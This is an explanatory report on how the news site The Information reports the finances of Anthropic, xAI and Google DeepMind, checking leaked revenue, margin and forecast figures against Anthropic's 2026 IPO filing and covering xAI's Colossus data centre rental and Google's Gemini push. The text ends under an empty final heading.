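# The Information's coverage of Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as businesses

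## What is The Information, and how does it learn what private AI companies earn?

The Information is an American technology news site, mostly for paying readers. Jessica Lessin, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, founded it in San Francisco in 2013 and still runs it as chief executive and editor-in-chief. Much of its recent reporting covers frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its main rivals include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as a safety-focused company; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. For years, much of what the public knew about Anthropic's revenue, costs and fundraising came from leaks to reporters, and many of those leaks went to The Information.

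### Who pays for it

Lessin started the site with family money and no venture capital, according to *Inside (The) Information* (2016), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. By then it was cash flow positive, meaning it took in more cash than it spent, which is not the same as an accounting profit. Nieman Lab (2021) described the company as profitable, still free of advertising and wholly owned by Lessin.

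A standard subscription to The Information costs $399 a year, the same as in 2016. The site has since added a "Pro" version with databases and organisation charts for $749 to $999. In 2016 Lessin announced a $10,000 tier that would give hedge funds, venture capitalists and private equity managers private monthly calls with the reporting team. Some readers are therefore investors, which probably explains much of the site's interest in other companies' revenue figures.

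The Information now relies less on subscriptions than it used to. They brought in over 90 percent of revenue in 2018, when Lessin said in Digiday's *The Information’s Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism* that the company did not have a salesperson. In the first half of 2026, revenue and profit rose 30 percent, and the growth came from advertising and sponsorships, as Roush (2026) reported in *The Information’s Lessin explains its growth*; Lessin called subscriptions "definitely the harder part of the business". The site's head of advertising expects video alone to bring in at least $10 million a year by 2027, according to Axios' *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show* (2026). The consulting firm EY is sponsoring the AI show's whole first season.

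Several of The Information's sponsors sell AI products or services. The Information named EY and Nebius, which rents out computing capacity for AI, as presenting partners of its San Francisco AI conference in September 2026, and it listed executives of both companies as speakers. It also listed executives of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as speakers, though neither lab was a listed partner. The site also publishes sponsored articles, which it labels "Partner Content", under a separate byline, The Information Partnerships.

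The Information's closest financial link on record to one of the labs is through Amazon. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, was the launch sponsor of the site's daily video show, as Axios reported in *The Information launches new video product called TITV* (2025). Amazon is also one of Anthropic's backers, as two of the site's reporters, Heeter and Palazzolo, noted in the first line of *Anthropic Projects At Least $850 Million in Annualized Revenue Rate Next Year*. These ties are not evidence that the sponsorship changed any story.

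Lessin's family has older ties to Facebook, now Meta, which trains its own AI models. Mark Zuckerberg bought a start-up from her husband, Sam Lessin, in 2010, hired him, and was a groomsman at the couple's wedding. CJR reported complaints in Silicon Valley that she was too close to the people she covered. She replied that subscribers know which stories are true and tough, and that failing to write those is "bad for business". Sam Lessin is now a general partner at the investment firm Slow Ventures, and The Information lists him, half-jokingly, as its "intern". Slow Ventures' published portfolio names no frontier lab, but it ends with "And Many More", so the firm could still have a stake in one. Of her own investments, an undated biography, *About Jessica Lessin*, mentions only those in news start-ups.

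Many publishers have a more direct tie to the labs because they sell them articles for use in AI products. Lessin attacked that practice in a 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*. Digiday's *The pros and cons of publishers’ AI licensing deals* quotes her as writing that publishers who signed with OpenAI were trading "their own hard-earned credibility for a little cash".

### How the numbers get out

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish their accounts, but they do show them to some people, such as senior staff, shareholders, lenders and prospective investors. The Information got its figures from people with that kind of access. Reuters and other outlets then repeated the figures, crediting The Information, and so brought them to people who hadn't seen the original article. Google DeepMind is different because it belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that reports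 its results every quarter.

The reporters hardly ever name a source, so readers have to judge the sourcing by how it is described. In March 2025 The Information attributed its figure for Anthropic's latest revenue to "a person who has seen the numbers". That person had looked at figures, not merely heard them mentioned, but the description doesn't show who drew them up, for what purpose, or whether the person works for Anthropic or might invest in it. Heeter and Palazzolo relied on "two people with knowledge of its financial picture", a vaguer description of access. Two sources also confirm less than they seem to if both have read the same investor presentation. Stories about decisions inside a company can describe their sources more exactly. For a story on a Microsoft hiring freeze, The Information cited three current employees with direct knowledge of the decision. A headline such as "Internal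 Projections Show", on a story by the site's finance reporter Sri Muppidi, points to a document.

It matters even more whether the number is a result or a forecast. A result is money that customers have already paid or owe, while a forecast in an investor presentation is the company's own estimate, written for people it wants to persuade. Such estimates can change quickly. In late 2023, Heeter and Palazzolo reported that Anthropic was projecting a revenue pace of more than $850 million a year by the end of 2024, up from the $500 million it had given some investors three months earlier. They wrote that the reason for the increase was unclear. Both figures were accurate reports of Anthropic's projections, not of revenue it had earned.

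A leaked forecast is most useful while a company is raising money. If investors will pay 20 times next year's expected revenue, raising the expectation from $500 million to $850 million lifts the price of the company from $10 billion to $17 billion without any new customers. The company then gives up a smaller share of itself for the same cash, which also benefits earlier investors and employees who hold stock. Press coverage can help by making other investors afraid of missing out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation* (2026), a secondhand report, connects Anthropic's growth with the tough terms it could set in its September 2025 fundraising. An investor who wants a lower price, or a rival lab, would rather see a story about costs. These motives don't show who leaked any particular figure, and a source with an interest may still be passing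 on a correct number.

### What the figures measure

The same March 2025 article, by Juro Osawa, Natasha Mascarenhas and Stephanie Palazzolo, gives both monthly and annualized revenue for Anthropic. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The article reported that Anthropic was generating more than $115 million a month. Twelve times $115 million is $1.38 billion, and the article gives annualized revenue of $1.4 billion, up from $1 billion at the end of 2024. Anthropic had not earned $1.4 billion over any year, and would do so over the next twelve months only if monthly sales stayed the same.

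The article then compared this pace of $1.4 billion a year with two forecasts of Anthropic's total revenue for 2025, a "base case" of $2 billion and an optimistic one of $4 billion. The pace was below both forecasts, but it was rising. If annualized revenue kept climbing by about $200 million a month, as it had since December, it would reach $3.4 billion by the end of the year, and revenue for 2025 would total about $2.2 billion. If it instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, the total would be about $3.2 billion. Either way, Anthropic would beat the base case and miss the optimistic one, as the three reporters concluded.

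Reuters' own sources allow a partial check. *Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (Reuters, 2025) cites two people who put the annualized figure for December 2024 at nearly $1 billion, in line with The Information. One of them said it had crossed $2 billion around the end of March. That is harder to reconcile with The Information, where Amir Efrati wrote on 31 March that Anthropic was bringing in about $120 million a month, or $1.44 billion a year. Most likely, Efrati's figure was some weeks old and Reuters' source was counting the newest sales, but neither article gives the exact period, which makes the figures much less useful for a company growing this fast.

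How a company calculates its run rate can also change the figure. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to a person with direct knowledge of its finances cited by Muppidi in The Information in March 2026. She wrote that Anthropic's approach is similar. This method covers 52 weeks using periods of equal length, whereas calendar months vary. With identical sales every day, a run rate based on a 31-day month is about 11 percent higher than one based on a 28-day February.

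Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI company are mainly servers. The Decoder puts Anthropic's gross margin at minus 94 percent in 2024 and plus 40 percent in 2025. By those figures, the company spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid in 2024, and 60 cents in 2025.

A company with a healthy gross margin can still spend more cash than it brings in, because gross margin leaves out most salaries and the cost of developing new models. Cash burn, which includes those costs, is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash its business brings in. Investors or lenders have to cover the difference. Cash burn figures can be very large, and they are also often forecasts. According to one headline in The Information, Wall Street expects SpaceX, the Musk company that absorbed xAI, to burn $350 billion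 through 2030.

A company's valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors pay for part of it. An investor who pays $1 billion for 2 percent of a lab values it at $50 billion. Efrati's column of 31 March 2025, "XAI Makes Anthropic Look Cheap", compared Anthropic's $60 billion valuation, about 42 times its annualized revenue, with the $80 billion that Musk claimed for xAI. Musk's number came from merging xAI with X, his own social network, so it is much weaker evidence of xAI's value than a price paid by an outside investor.

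### Exclusives and newsletters

The site marks its main news stories "Exclusive", and these tend to open with a finding and its source. Interpretation appears mostly in the newsletters. Palazzolo leads AI Agenda, and Martin Peers usually writes The Briefing, a column on the day's business news. According to The Information's homepage in early 2026, subscribers get AI Agenda four times a week and The Briefing five times. Dealmaker covers start-up finance. The newsletters also break some news. For example, the $1.4 billion figure of March 2025 first ran in AI Agenda.

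The newsletter writers make arguments and sometimes guess. In July 2025 Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in AI Agenda that recent growth left "no choice" but to take the labs' revenue projections seriously. They also guessed in that column that the profit margins of Cursor, a coding tool built partly on Anthropic's models, were "probably not great right now". The Information ran this under the same banner as its sourced figures, so a hurried reader could mistake the guess for sourced reporting.

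Peers is more sceptical of the numbers. In April 2026 he complained in The Information that the labs' habit of quoting monthly or annualized revenue was "getting old" and was not what investors needed to know. He wanted both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public so that they would publish proper accounts. He still used the figures, under a headline suggesting that OpenAI was overvalued. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, about 13 times its annualized revenue of $30 billion, and OpenAI at $852 billion, more than 35 times its $24 billion. The comparison makes Anthropic look cheaper than it was, because investors had set its valuation in February, when by Peers's own account its annualized revenue was less than half as high. On that earlier revenue the multiple was above 25, still lower than OpenAI's but much closer to it.

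The main reporters are Palazzolo and Muppidi on Anthropic's finances, Cory Weinberg and Theo Wayt on SpaceX and xAI, Anissa Gardizy on data centres, and Efrati and Erin Woo on Google.

Lessin put nearly everything behind a hard paywall from the start, as Owens recounts in *Inside The Information's paywall strategy*. This report, like any account written from outside the paywall, relies on free opening paragraphs, newsletters that can be read in full, and other outlets' accounts of its stories. Those accounts can obscure where a number came from. For example, The Decoder credited The Information with the news that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, but according to Peers, Anthropic had announced that figure itself.

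## What did it report about Anthropic's finances, and were the figures right?

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, appeared on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. Those results confirm The Information's earlier reports of what Anthropic was earning. The revenue forecasts The Information obtained were mostly far too low, because Anthropic had underestimated its growth.

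### Forecasts and outcomes

In February 2025 The Information reported Anthropic's revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2027. It also reported that the company expected its cash burn to fall from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, and to end in 2027. Nair and Dey summarised the article for Reuters in *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027*. The Information published new forecasts in November 2025, which The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* lists by year. In early 2026 Muppidi wrote in The Information that Anthropic had raised its revenue forecasts again. Its costs were growing even faster, so it now expected to become cash flow positive in 2028, a year later than before.

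Most of the outcomes in the table come from Anthropic's filings, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The revenue for the latest four quarters comes from *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026), and the annualized revenue for October 2026 comes from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Date of report | Anthropic's forecast | Later outcome |
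|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Annualized revenue above $850 million at the end of 2024 | About $1 billion |
| February 2025 | Revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 | $4.585 billion |
| February 2025 | Revenue of $12 billion to $34.5 billion in 2027 | $35.3 billion in the four quarters to September 2026 |
| February 2025 | Cash burn of $3 billion in 2025 | Operations used $2 billion in the first nine months |
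| November 2025 | Revenue of $4.7 billion in 2025 | $4.585 billion |
| November 2025 | Revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026 | $33.242 billion in the first nine months |
| November 2025 | Revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028 | Annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 | $33.242 billion in the first nine months |
| Early 2026 | Revenue of $55 billion in 2027 | Annualized revenue of $81 billion in October 2026 |
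| Early 2026 | Positive cash flow in 2028 | Operations brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

The forecasts for 2026 were the least accurate. Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter, $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third. The total of $33.242 billion is already 85 percent more than $18 billion, the highest figure it had forecast for the whole year. At the end of June it was $1.7 billion short of that forecast, which is less than ten days' revenue at the third quarter's average of $184 million a day. Sales were probably a little slower at the start of the quarter, so Anthropic passed the forecast around the middle of July.

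The high forecast for 2027 seemed extravagant in February 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $2 billion. Anthropic matched it over the four quarters to September 2026, fifteen months early. By August 2026 its forecast for 2028 was $190 billion to $200 billion, according to Outlook Business, up from $70 billion nine months earlier.

Cash flow also turned positive much sooner than Anthropic had expected. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026 and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Cash flow may not stay positive, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Tully found that 70 percent of the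 value of Anthropic's seven main infrastructure contracts, including one with xAI's parent SpaceX, is non-cancellable. If those bills exceed sales in 2027, the forecast of positive cash flow in 2028 could still prove about right.

The net loss in the filing is a poor measure of how Anthropic's business performed. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar financing. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the lenders, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. Its operating loss for the same period was $1.26 billion.

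### Whose errors were they?

The filing also helps explain why The Information's revenue figure for March 2025 was lower than Reuters'. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026). Subtracting that and third-quarter revenue from the nine-month total leaves $376 million for the first quarter. If monthly sales grew at a steady rate from roughly $83 million in December 2024, they were about $124 million in February and $151 million in March. Both outlets were probably right. The Information's $115 million to $120 million a month is close to the February figure, and by the last days of March the pace would have been about $2 billion a year, which was Reuters' figure.

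The Information reported in July 2025 that Anthropic had $4 billion of annualized revenue, which is also plausible. The report came at the start of the third quarter, and the figure falls between Anthropic's annualized sales for the second quarter, $3.1 billion, and for the third, $5.5 billion.

The reporters' own predictions were less accurate. Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo had expected Anthropic's 2025 revenue to miss the optimistic case of $4 billion, but it passed that figure. Palazzolo had changed her mind by July, writing with Efrati in The Information that $4 billion of actual revenue looked "well within sight".

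Nobody has published the forecasts themselves, so we can't directly check that The Information copied them correctly, but the reported figures are consistent with one another. According to Muppidi's headline, Anthropic raised its 2026 forecast by 20 percent, and 20 percent more than the $15.2 billion reported in November is $18.2 billion. She also wrote that $18 billion would be quadruple the previous year's sales, and four times the $4.585 billion in the filing is $18.3 billion. The most likely explanation is that The Information reported the forecasts accurately and Anthropic's forecasts were wrong.

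The $18 billion forecast was too low, an unusual error for a company raising money. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A forecast made before that jump was out of date within months. The $4.7 billion forecast for 2025 was closer, at about 2.5 percent too high.

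### The gross margin reports

Anthropic was too optimistic about its gross margin. Muppidi reported in The Information that the company had aimed for 50 percent in 2025 but said in December that it expected 40 percent. OpenAI missed its own goal by more, with a margin of 33 percent against a forecast of 46. Muppidi attributed the pressure on margins to the cost of cloud servers, which had risen faster than revenue.

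The older figures are harder to reconcile. The Information, in a summary of one of its articles, put Anthropic's gross margin for December 2023 at 50 to 55 percent after the costs of servers and customer support, citing people with direct knowledge of the figures. The average for cloud software companies was 77 percent. It later reported a gross margin of minus 94 percent for Anthropic for the whole of 2024, a fall of nearly 150 percentage points.

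Free users account for little of the difference. The minus 94 percent figure covers only paying users, and including free users lowers it to minus 109 percent, according to The Decoder.

The gap between the two margins is small in dollars. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, which implies about $380 million for 2024. At a margin of minus 94 percent, serving customers cost about $740 million. At 50 to 55 percent, it would have cost about $180 million. The difference of roughly $560 million is a tenth of the $5.6 billion in cash that Anthropic reportedly burned in 2024. An AI company can use the same servers to train models and to answer customers' requests, so it has to decide how to divide the cost. Counting a modest share of research spending as the cost of serving customers could turn a positive margin into a deeply negative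 one.

There are other possible explanations. December 2023 was a single month, and Anthropic may have spent long stretches of 2024 paying for servers before it had enough customers to use them. One calculation could count payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude as a direct cost, and another could count them as a marketing expense. Or the business may really have become less profitable for a time, if newer models cost more to run and prices didn't keep up. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

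Gross margin still depends heavily on which costs are counted. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Shao that Anthropic's implied gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 85 percent, already above the 77 percent Anthropic had hoped to reach by 2028. That margin implies that serving customers cost about $2.5 billion. Anthropic's whole bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion, most of it for training and research. Subtracting the whole bill from revenue would leave 42 percent, though Sacra warns that a figure calculated this way isn't a gross margin. The rise from 40 percent to 85 percent may therefore partly reflect a change in which costs Anthropic counts.

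### Who pays Anthropic, and how it counts the money

Palazzolo and Efrati also reported in their July 2025 newsletter that nearly all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic earned most of its revenue from developers, who paid to use its models in their own software, especially for writing and correcting code. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue this way in the first nine months of 2026, when usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of the total, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion.

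In the newsletter, Palazzolo and Efrati worried mainly about the coding tool Cursor. Its rapid growth was adding to Anthropic's sales, but Cursor was trying to develop its own models so that it could keep more of what its customers paid. Anthropic had released a competing product, Claude Code, but the two doubted it would be strong enough to produce the $15 billion that Anthropic projected from business subscriptions in 2027.

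Cursor did release its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Anthropic's revenue kept multiplying. No customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the top five provided about 25 percent. The $15 billion projection is harder to judge, because large customers now pay usage fees on top of their subscriptions. Anthropic depends more on Amazon, Google and Microsoft than on its largest customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, pointed out that their cloud marketplaces handle nearly half of Anthropic's revenue while their own products compete with Claude.

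Sales through those marketplaces also complicate comparisons with other labs. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, a lab that reports gross revenue records $100 and treats the $20 as a cost, while a lab that reports net revenue records $80. The lab keeps $80 either way. Futurum Group argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's gross accounting made its headline figures look larger than those of companies that report net.

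In March 2026 The Information published "The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth", Muppidi's article on how the labs calculate annualized revenue, and the filing mostly confirms it. Ehsan found that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the end of 2024, a year in which it earned roughly $380 million.

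In May 2026, Laura Bratton and Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that customers were accepting Anthropic's price increases. The software company ServiceNow had already used up its annual budget for Anthropic's tools. At PagerDuty, which helps engineers respond to outages, the chief information officer was preparing for volatile costs as 1,200 employees began using Anthropic's products. A day later, Bratton described how hard it was for such customers to predict their bills.

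Anthropic's pricing power had limits, though. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47.

### The public offering

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The Information covered these funding rounds and then the preparations for the public offering. In early 2026, Muppidi wrote that bankers expected a listing as soon as late that year, which proved correct. That summer, one of The Information's newsletters said the listing could come as soon as September, which was two months too early. It also mentioned Weinberg's exclusive that Anthropic was considering making ordinary employees, not only executives, sell their shares on fixed schedules.

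By then other outlets were getting some of the most important numbers first. Bloomberg obtained the second-quarter revenue in August. The *Financial Times* was first to report third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic had given potential investors that figure at a meeting in San Francisco on 14 October.

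Weinberg's article about the meeting, The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, focused on how the figure would affect the share price. Some attendees now expected Anthropic to have to limit its valuation target. Peers went further in The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?*, suggesting that the company had waited too long to go public.

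The filing confirmed the slowdown. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the slowdown was not just the usual fall in percentage growth as a company gets larger. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion.

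Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slower sales partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Annualized revenue did rise in October, from about $71 billion to $81 billion by Ehsan's calculation, but Anthropic warned that this growth would slow, possibly sharply.

According to press reports that Shao cites, Anthropic had been seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and large investors were pressing for the lower end. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. On the same share count, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so the investors Weinberg spoke of were right about the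 price Anthropic would get.

Peers's argument looks weaker. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) noted that the shares closed the first day 17 percent above the offer price while American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. An earlier sale might have gone better still, but private investors had valued the company at more than $500 billion less in May.

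## What did it report about xAI's data centres and Google DeepMind's race with OpenAI?

Anthropic rents some of its compute from xAI, in a data centre that xAI built to train Grok, a competitor to Claude. The Information reported on the data centre in 2024, when it was only a plan, and again in 2026, when Anthropic took it over. Google spent 2023 trying to catch up with OpenAI, but by late 2025 The Information was running a column on how OpenAI had fallen behind.

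### Musk's supercomputer

In May 2024 Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information on a presentation Musk had just given to investors. xAI planned to connect 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then its flagship AI processors, into a single computer that Musk called a "gigafactory of compute". He wanted it running by the autumn of 2025 and said he would hold himself personally responsible for meeting that date. He said it would be at least four times as large as the biggest existing clusters of AI chips, which implies that none had more than about 25,000.

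Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer, The Information reports* (2024) repeated the figures correctly and also relayed that xAI might work with Oracle on the project. It added that Musk had said training Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s and Grok 3 would need 100,000. The Decoder compared the plan with Meta's goal of having 340,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but Meta's total covered many separate clusters. The size of a single connected cluster matters more for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

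xAI exceeded the ambitious plan Gardizy had reported, and Musk beat his deadline by about a year. The data centre, called Colossus, is in Memphis, Tennessee. It began operating in July 2024, according to a vendor's blog post, Basenor's *xAI Reaches Break-Even by Owning Its Compute Infrastructure*, and Digitimes put the construction time at 122 days. A data centre can open before all its chips are running, so xAI may have reached the full 100,000 somewhat later. By May 2026 Colossus had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, some newer than the H100, and over 300 megawatts of capacity, as Markman (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Signed A Compute Deal With Elon Musk's SpaceX*.

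xAI built its Memphis sites quickly, but they relied on mobile gas turbines and Tesla batteries for power, and one hadn't run as consistently as conventional data centres, according to Peers (2026) in *The Briefing*.

### Was xAI worth $80 billion?

In his March 2025 column for The Information, "XAI Makes Anthropic Look Cheap", Efrati did not dispute Musk's $80 billion valuation of xAI but asked how the company would build a business as OpenAI and Anthropic had. xAI had little revenue, and would have needed about $1.9 billion a year to match Anthropic's valuation of about 42 times annualized revenue.

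A young company can have a high price relative to its revenue without being overvalued. Efrati had made a similar comparison in The Information in October 2023, under the headline "Anthropic Makes OpenAI Look Cheap". Anthropic's revenue then grew so fast that its 2023 price now looks low, and xAI's revenue could have grown the same way.

Tunguz found in SpaceX's prospectus that the company's AI business, which now includes xAI, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, including advertising and subscriptions on X. Anthropic, which doesn't own a social network, took in $4.585 billion. According to The Decoder, SpaceX's AI business lost $6.36 billion in 2025, about twice its revenue, up from a loss of $1.56 billion in 2024.

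Investors still paid more for xAI, valuing it at $230 billion in January 2026, according to AIChief. That was nearly three times Musk's figure, though the later valuation also covered X. Efrati was right that Anthropic was the cheaper of the two, as its valuation rose about sixfold between March 2025 and February 2026.

Bloomberg broke the most important story about xAI's cash burn, reporting in June 2025 that the company expected to burn about $13 billion that year. InvestmentNews carried the article as *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt*. Musk replied that Bloomberg was "talking nonsense", but SpaceX's prospectus supports the report, because it shows that the AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital investment alone in 2025. The forecast may still have been a little high. Internal documents that Bloomberg later obtained showed that xAI spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine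 months of 2025, a pace of about $10.4 billion a year.

The projection that SpaceX will burn $350 billion came from Goldman Sachs's financial models, according to The Information's description of its video show on 5 June 2026, though the headline presents it as Wall Street's expectation. The projection also covers rockets and satellites, so it isn't specific to xAI.

### The merger and the departures

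SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI in February 2026. Musk said SpaceX bought it to build data centres in orbit, which he considers the cheapest way to produce compute. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by then.

Theo Wayt reported in The Information on 14 May that the other two co-founders had also left. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since the merger, he wrote, citing several people with knowledge of the moves. The headline named Meta and Thinking Machines, another AI start-up, among the companies hiring them. The figure combines layoffs, firings and resignations, so it doesn't show how many people chose to leave, and its importance depends on how many worked on Grok before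 the departures. The loss of every co-founder but one is stronger evidence of trouble.

Peers later discussed some of the causes on the video show. Musk had a habit of firing researchers over unrealistic deadlines, and xAI's staff had used personal accounts to access Anthropic's models.

The merger also made SpaceX look worse to investors just as it was preparing to go public. The Information reported that SpaceX's revenue growth slowed to 15 percent in the first quarter and described its finances as deteriorating.

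### Renting out Colossus

On 6 May 2026 SpaceX announced that xAI would rent servers to Anthropic. The next day Palazzolo and Gardizy explained in The Information that OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers were overloaded while xAI's were less busy, and that the spare capacity was costing SpaceX billions. The deal covered essentially all of xAI's Colossus data centre. They wrote that its 300 megawatts equalled about one-sixth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

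SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and a newer site, Colossus II, with lower fees in the first two months. The total over the full term is nearly $45 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at the full rate SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any one time.

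On the day of the announcement, Peers asked, "Is xAI the next CoreWeave?" CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that buys AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, and rents them out. Peers reasoned that labs with leading models need all the compute they can get and that most would never rent theirs out. The simplest explanation was that xAI had capacity to spare because few people used Grok. In May 2026 Grok had 3 percent of web traffic to chatbots, against 65 percent for ChatGPT and 22 percent for Gemini, according to Similarweb data in Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026).

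A lab may also rent out compute that it could have used itself. Google rents compute to Anthropic, although Erin Woo reported in The Information in December 2025 that Google didn't have enough chips for its own teams. But Google already had a large cloud business. xAI had no such business and its servers were underused, so Peers's explanation is still the most likely.

The answer matters to SpaceX's shareholders because CoreWeave had about as much computing power as xAI at the time of the deal, but investors valued CoreWeave at less than a third of xAI's $230 billion. Peers suspected that Musk talked about data centres in space partly to avoid comparison with CoreWeave.

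By revenue, xAI has become mainly a rental business. Anthropic's payments come to $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. Google has also begun renting capacity from SpaceX, as Alderson pointed out in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (a REIT is a company that owns property and collects rent). Peers also mentioned an earlier deal with Cursor, but that is weaker evidence because SpaceX was buying Cursor. According to the prospectus, xAI was still training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

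Peers also doubted that xAI would be good at the business, given its power problems. Musk added another risk for customers by writing on X that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was not in the press release. Musk didn't define harm.

### Google's attempt to catch up

Google had done much of the research behind chatbots, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first, in November 2022. When Google offered its own chatbot, Bard, to selected testers in February 2023, The Information commented in a column, "It's about time." Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, seemed to have gained an edge over Google, "at least in public perception".

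In March Jon Victor and Efrati reported in The Information that Google and DeepMind had put aside their grudges to chase OpenAI. Google's two main AI research groups had been Google Brain, which worked inside the company, and DeepMind, a lab Google had bought whose work often had no direct use in its products. The two were now working together on Gemini, a new family of models. Palazzolo later called this a "forced marriage" in The Information. Google confirmed the basic point on 20 April, when it combined the groups as Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2023).

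By September Google was testing Gemini with a small group of outside companies. Victor reported in The Information on 18 September that OpenAI was hurrying to release image features for GPT-4, its best model, before Gemini came out. OpenAI had previewed the features in March but had given them to only one company, which made technology for blind people. A week after Victor's article, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon handle images and speech. Google didn't release Gemini until December, so OpenAI released its features first.

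Victor described the effect on Google's staff in The Information in October. Managers told the Bard team, which had grown to several hundred people, to work at "Bard speed". A feature that might once have taken three months now took a week, and the lawyers could finish reviewing one in a day. These examples show how fast the team could work, but they don't establish how long a typical review took. Victor's sources, who had worked on Bard, said the new pace startled some colleagues and invigorated others.

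Late in the year, Google released Gemini Pro, which Peers, writing in The Information, considered comparable to what OpenAI had offered a year before. The Information had been first to report that the more capable Gemini Ultra would not be ready until January at the earliest. Peers wrote that a company so slow to respond gave little reason for confidence "in its ability to do much of anything". He noted that Alphabet's shares fell that day and that investors valued the company at a lower multiple of expected sales than even Meta.

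Peers was right about the delay, but he drew too broad a conclusion from it. Two months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued almost the opposite, telling a federal judge in Washington that AI could make Google much more powerful. Nadella had an interest in making a competitor sound dangerous, and The Information's Aaron Holmes pointed out that Nadella had been far more cheerful in February. Even so, Nadella was closer than Peers to being right about the next two years.

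### Who was ahead?

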